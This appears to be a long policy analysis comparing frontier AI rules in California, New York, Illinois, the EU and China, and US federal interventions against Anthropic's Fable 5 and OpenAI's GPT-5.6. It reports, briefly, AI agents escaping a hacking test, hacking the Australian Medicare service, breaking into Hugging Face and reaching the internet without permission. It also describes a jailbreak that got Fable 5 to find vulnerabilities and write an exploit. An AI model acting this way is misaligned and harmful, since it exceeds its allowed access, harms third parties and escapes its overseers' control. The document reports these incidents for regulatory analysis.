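The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That total would include the training behind a model like o1, but not the extra computing such a model uses to answer each question. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar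 year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it applies safeguards, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

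The developer sets its own limits. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". The law mainly makes a company's promises enforceable. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains all this. The developer can publish the report at the same time as it opens the model to customers, and no official has to read it first.

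"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore deploys a model when it lets partners use it for their own work, but not when it gives independent testers access. Access for pilot customers could be argued either way. The developer's framework has to explain when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a company could compare each update only with the last one and let small changes add up without a new report.

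The other kind of report doesn't depend on release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Under these rules, Anthropic didn't have to report anything on 24 February 2026, when it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. If it had sent its previous summary the day before, the next would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after selected partners got the model. Anthropic did have to publish a report when it gave those partners access on 7 April. It doesn't have to publish one for Model 2 unless it releases the model, so the confidential summaries are the only regular reports on Model 2's risks that the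 state would receive.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law relies more on trust than on verification, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, test a model or visit a company. Officials may learn more from employees, because the law protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports.

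Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, although several violations would cost more.

The first public accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Vague wording gives a company a defence when it writes the rules it must follow, but the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no lawsuit appears to have followed by early December.

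Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The xAI investigation in the title is about sexualised images, not SB 53.

### New York's supervisor

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including its thresholds and its requirements for a published framework, a report at release and summaries of internal risk.

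New York's law adds a specialist supervisor, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose costs developers share. The office can write further rules, for example to require more information after an incident. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

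One clause of the act requires large developers to register, but not to get their models approved. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't let officials reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will learn from these statements which companies to supervise, but not which models they have.

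New York legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have used this prohibition even against a company that followed a weak framework perfectly, but later amendments removed it. An earlier requirement for outside auditors was also dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

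### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise resembles the New York law, with the same thresholds, maximum penalties and 72-hour deadline, and a similar registration requirement. Its duty to publish a framework also does not take effect until 2028, although California already requires one from the same companies.

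The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what the auditor examined. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit is a violation, and a bad result, though not a violation in itself, could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer had broken its own framework.

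Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law doesn't mention testing models without safeguards, reading logs or interviewing staff, so a developer could argue that providing documents is enough. The access auditors get will depend largely on what they insist on. State officials are guaranteed only the redacted report, so they may not be able to check whether the redacted evidence supports the finding.

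The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Gujarat's polluting plants had the same control over their auditors. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier AI has no such standards yet.

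The audit duty begins in nearly 13 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, they will be about eight times as long by then. The first audit findings will come later.

California has started to build a supply of auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. In September 2026 it passed one law setting up a framework for independent audits and another creating a public register of AI auditors. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, overstates what the laws require. SB 1047 had included outside audits, but SB 53 left them out. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). On 18 November the state recommended new legislation with safety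 standards and ongoing oversight of developers, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### Would the incidents of 2026 have counted?

All three states define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same way. The definition covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, as well as harm on the catastrophic scale. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

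The attack on Hugging Face probably didn't meet the first three conditions, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception condition is harder to apply. OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a hacking test, but a lawyer could argue that they weren't deceiving OpenAI, or that the event didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The same problem applies to the Medicare breach. If the law had covered it, a 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI documented the breach would have expired more than three weeks before the company told the Australian agency. A short deadline is of little use if the developer can reasonably conclude that the event doesn't qualify. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would be an obvious start.

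Supporters of the state laws have a good case for starting with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Detailed rules written in early 2024, for example, might have missed reasoning models altogether. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who also welcomes the three laws, wants states to align on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified information (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in facing one regulator instead of several, but his point about expertise is fair. Until a federal law provides for such reviews, state officials will therefore have to rely largely on what developers and their auditors tell them.

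### What reaches the EU AI Office before release?

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing for large training runs in advance, so the AI Office can learn about a model before it exists. The Commission says the duty applies when a company knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Of all these laws, the Act does the most to give a regulator early notice of individual models.

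The Act also requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must have technical documentation ready in case the AI Office asks for it. The details are in the *Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission, but Meta refused.

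Signatories have to give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a *Model Report*. The report explains what the model can do, how the company tested it and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the report isn't ready, the AI Office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days. The code also requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves and don't need the AI Office's agreement before launch.

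Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its developer trains further usually still counts as the same model. But a signatory to the code must revise its Model Report when it has reason to think that its safety argument no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or caused a serious incident. If the signatory itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

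The laws only partly cover internal deployment. The Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The code requires signatories to assess risks during development and to protect unreleased weights, which helps with a model its developer intends to sell. A model like Model 2, which its developer has no plans to sell, could probably stay outside most of these rules.

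### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, while several bodies share enforcement of the Act's other rules. The powers that Wilson Sonsini listed became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The power to fine comes from Article 101 of the Act, and the others from Articles 91 to 93.

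Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. Refusing is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so a company can't avoid a fine by hiding evidence of another breach.

Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and access the model through its API or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Neither article clearly lets officials search a developer's offices or question its staff, which limits what they could learn about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

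Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission must find grounds for using this power. A developer can launch without permission, so a model may have been on sale for months before an evaluation is complete.

The fines are far larger than those in the American states. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

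The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any formal evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers by early December 2026. In the year before the powers took effect, the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about assessing and reducing risks. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules*. In January, the Commission opened an investigation into X over images made by Grok, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

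Four months of apparent silence is weak evidence of how firm the office will be, since a careful investigation could easily take longer. Staffing is a more serious concern. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

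### Permission before release in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

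The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the service itself before sending the file to the national office. This is formally a filing, but it works much like approval because in practice a company can't open its chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts it. Baidu launched Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after getting permission.

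To meet a technical standard published in 2024, a company must show that it has a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company must reassess the service after an important update. Officials can inspect services after launch and order a company to suspend one.

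By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing, so a government can run an approval system for AI on a large scale. But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. A model can also pass while giving unacceptable answers one time in ten. That error rate may be tolerable for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, but it is too high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

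The Chinese system is practical because officials have written fairly exact questions and pass marks, but these don't yet exist for severe risks. The system also gives the government control over what chatbots say about politics, which is a reason to be wary of letting officials choose the criteria. It doesn't cover developers that use a model only internally.

### Who can stop, audit or look inside?

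China's regulator can stop a public release before it happens. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model once it has grounds, but developers don't need its permission to launch. None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because a model is dangerous.

Only Illinois requires an annual outside audit of the company. The EU code requires outside evaluation of many individual models, which is narrower.

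All three state laws cover internal deployment, through frameworks, confidential summaries and incident reports. The EU rules cover it mainly for models intended for the market, and the Chinese measures don't cover it.

| Law | Trigger | Object | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Release; every three months for internal risk; serious incidents | The company's framework and each released model | Published reports; up to $1 million per violation |
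| New York, RAISE (from January 2027) | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, with a dedicated supervisor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same, plus yearly registration and, from 2028, a yearly audit | The same, plus the company's compliance and internal controls | Published audit findings; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
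| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Crossing the computing threshold; release; material changes; every six months for the most capable models | Mainly the model, plus the company's framework | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; power to restrict, withdraw or recall |
| China, Interim Measures | Public launch; important updates | The service offered to the public | No public launch until the regulator accepts the filing; suspension afterwards |

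## What happened when the US government began to hold back releases?

No US statute lets officials block the release of a model because it is dangerous. Yet in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw a model that was already on sale and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

### An order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other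 trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days come before a model's first release to partners, so officials would see the model earlier than under a rule tied to general release. If Anthropic had followed this timetable with Mythos Preview, the government could have had the model from 8 March, a month before the partners did. Anthropic's staff started using it 12 days before 8 March.

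The order also contains two disclaimers. It doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, which sounded reassuring to developers. It also gives nobody a right that they could enforce against the government, so a developer with a complaint about its treatment couldn't rely on the order in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The criteria are narrow in at least one way, since the classified test measures hacking. A model wouldn't be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

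### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

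The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

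Anthropic gave a fuller account after the dispute, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending itself with its own tests, but they are specific enough for others to repeat.

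The government still had good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and on the evening of 12 June nobody could be sure how much access the new method would give. A mistaken shutdown could also be reversed, unlike an attack on a power grid. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reported that the White House was concerned China might gain access to Mythos 5, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that this motive rests on anonymous sources.

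This argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies 18 days. In the inequality for judging a delay, H should count only the harm that a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. If Haiku 4.5 can exploit the same flaw, Fable 5 adds almost nothing to H. A method that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would add much more, and the government may have had unpublished evidence of such a method.

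An approval requirement might not have prevented the crisis. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An approver with those results would probably have allowed the release and received the Amazon report a few days later. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, so an approver needs to decide in advance how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model.

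On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's promises probably matter more than the filter, which fixed one narrow problem. The company also offered designated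 officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, which the "voluntary" framework was supposed to obtain.

### OpenAI limits a launch

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Anthropic's partners regained access to Mythos 5. The company had planned to make the model available to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

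The two interventions mainly restricted access for customers and partners, though the letter to Anthropic also covered its own foreign employees. On 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline, an internal OpenAI agent hacked the Australian Medicare service. Eight days after the government cleared GPT-5.6, Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents, some of which ran on a version of that model. Both breaches came from inside a developer, whereas officials had spent a month controlling customers' access.

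### The unpublished framework

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, listed basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and who has access to the text.

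The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and has developers share these models with the government close to release. If so, it leaves out models with published weights, which nobody can recall after release.

Approval before release also leaves out models that a developer never plans to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Officials who first see a model shortly before its launch can't do much about theft during training.

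### How a voluntary scheme can work as approval

Officials can control releases through this scheme without formally refusing any. The threshold for a covered model is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is above it. The newsletter writer hightechir adds in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government helps choose which partners get early access, so taking part gives a developer a commercial advantage.

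Companies that stay out can face export controls. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic formally restricted only foreigners, but the company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so Americans lost access too.

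After the government has done this once, a request may be enough the next time. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with the administration, but its executives very likely thought about what had just happened to their main rival.

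The result affects a launch much as an approval requirement would, but it lacks almost everything that an approval law would normally contain. Developers have no published requirements to meet, no deadline by which to expect an answer, and no procedure for appealing a refusal. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate its way back, and spent much of June meeting officials in Washington. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

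The penalty has limits. A developer that learned to verify its users' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans. The government's power would also be much weaker if the courts decided that using a model isn't an export.

### Is using a model an export?

An export usually means sending something abroad, but the rules also count a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Fable 5's users received any such technology. They get answers to their requests but never see the model's weights or source code.

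The department's past advice also weakens its case. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department can't do so now. One of the two rules Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

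The government could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. According to Harvard Law Review, the government's reply is unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

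On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the next developer to receive such a directive will be just as unsure whether it is lawful and have just as little time to decide whether to obey.

### Which faults belong to approval?

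Critics of these interventions include people who want much stronger regulation of AI and people who want very little. They have four main complaints, and a well-written approval law would remove some of them.

The doubtful legal authority is the easiest problem to fix, because Congress could pass a statute giving an agency the power to hold back a model. Anthropic, the company affected, said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

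Most of the secrecy is also specific to this version. China publishes the number of test questions and the pass marks a chatbot has to meet, though it keeps much else about its system secret. An American agency would have some reason to keep its hacking tests classified, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. It would have much less reason to hide which models the rules cover, how long a review may take and who makes the decision. The public learned what was in the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

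The complaint about unknown standards is harder to answer. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Publishing a rule wouldn't help much if officials don't know what to write in it. Salvador, who worked out an approval procedure in detail, couldn't list the requirements either. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others started to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon method would presumably score very low on the first. Such a scale could give an approver part of a standard, but it covers only one kind of failure.

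Any system with a veto risks favouritism, and this one does very little to limit that risk. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocking one company's model while letting a competitor's through. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk. The events of June don't prove that it treated Anthropic unfairly, since OpenAI's launch was also restricted, and Anthropic had released its model before the government acted while OpenAI agreed to wait. But without a published standard to judge the two decisions by, the government can't easily show that it was fair.

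Even an excellent statute would leave some problems. An approver that checks models at release would miss harm from internal use. It would also have to handle reports of new jailbreaks after every major launch. If one such report can take a developer's best product off the market for weeks, its competitors have a reason to send officials every flaw they find, and the developer has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in its own model.

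The critic Dean Ball urged people to challenge the government in court, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Ball thought a victory on free-speech grounds probably wouldn't make AI regulation impossible, partly because a government can regulate the developer as a company instead of deciding which models it may release.

### The White House turns to audit

In late September the administration moved some way in that direction. On the 29th, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The main text fits on one page. It commits the companies to four layers of checks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

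1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

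This design applies controls during training as well as after release, which addresses the biggest gap in the June interventions. OpenAI's agents were still in training when they first got onto the internet without permission in May, and a working version of the first layer should have caught them. The accord also provides a way for outside findings to reach the board, which a test before launch doesn't necessarily do.

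The accord is much weaker in its consequences because it is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does allow that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress counts among the American companies developing frontier models, isn't one of the six.

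The accord also didn't repeal anything. Lutnick can still reimpose controls on Anthropic's models under the terms of 30 June, and the unpublished framework is a separate scheme. The government can therefore hold back a release without having to publish its reasons, and it also asks developers to hire auditors.

The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies and agreed on some with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines. SpaceX now represents xAI.

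| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a project |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the full set of controls has to work |
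| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict they must be, and whether all six companies will use the same ones |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | What evidence the committee must have |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standards to audit against. The first board meetings will also come too early for outside auditors to have made a serious finding. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes between a few weeks and a few months, and a company that hires its auditor on 31 December has 31 days until the January deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI have an advantage because outside assessors have already started work at both.

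How useful these audits are will depend on what the auditor can access. A company could keep its promise by letting investigators search its logs and question its engineers, or merely by hiring a firm to send requests to its public models and read a few policies.

The accord also doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that it provides no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The companies under audit will therefore write much of the standard themselves, and unless something changes they will probably choose and pay the auditors too, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

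The task force may fill some of these gaps. It has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

The accord also doesn't require the company to show the audit findings to the public or the government. The auditor reports to the board committee. Illinois will require developers to publish audit findings, but only from 2028. Until then, a company could hire its auditor by December 31, receive a damning report in the spring and legally keep it private, unless the findings triggered a duty to report under another law.

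## Can approval and audit be combined?

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and the US government can already hold back a release, but nothing connects the audits to the government's decisions. An auditor could find that a developer's monitoring barely works, and the officials deciding whether to hold back its next model might never hear of it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress all proposed laws that would use both approval and audits.

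### OpenAI: evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't approve or block the model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

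The blueprint adds two scheduled checks. An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its own safety framework. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments. These would cover highly capable models in internal use, the security of model weights, internal monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI argues that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough of how abilities change over time. The assessors' findings would go to CAISI, whereas under the White House accord an auditor has to report only to the company's board.

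In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) describes the evaluation as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan accepts that it is valuable not to have a single government censor between a company and its customers. But for the worst risks, publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release, and a lawsuit afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

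Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that if the results were alarming enough, the government would act whether or not the law authorised it, and developers would understand what it wanted and respond. Given what happened in June, he is probably right. But such action would bring back the improvised veto, so the government may still have a veto in practice even if the statute doesn't include one.

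OpenAI's proposal would also require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That clause might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI would benefit from this plan because the company would keep the final say over its launches and Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones could work. Still, compulsory government testing and outside assessment of internal models would be more scrutiny than any US law now requires.

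### Anthropic: a veto on listed grounds

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. Under the framework, a developer would publish a system card whenever it made a model generally available that was materially more capable than its predecessors or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering every model it served to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it used internally. An independent evaluator would review the report, with access to the unredacted text and the most capable models, and could publish any criticism that didn't reveal confidential information.

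Because this rule applies only to models released for "general access", it doesn't cover limited releases. It wouldn't have required a system card when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic published one anyway, but if it hadn't, the public might have had to wait up to six months for the next risk report.

The framework then sets out options for blocking or deterring dangerous models. A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

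1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problems, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

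An official can establish the first three grounds without working out how dangerous a model is, which helps while the science is unsettled. Under the third ground, for example, an agency could have asked whether METR's ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 were enough.
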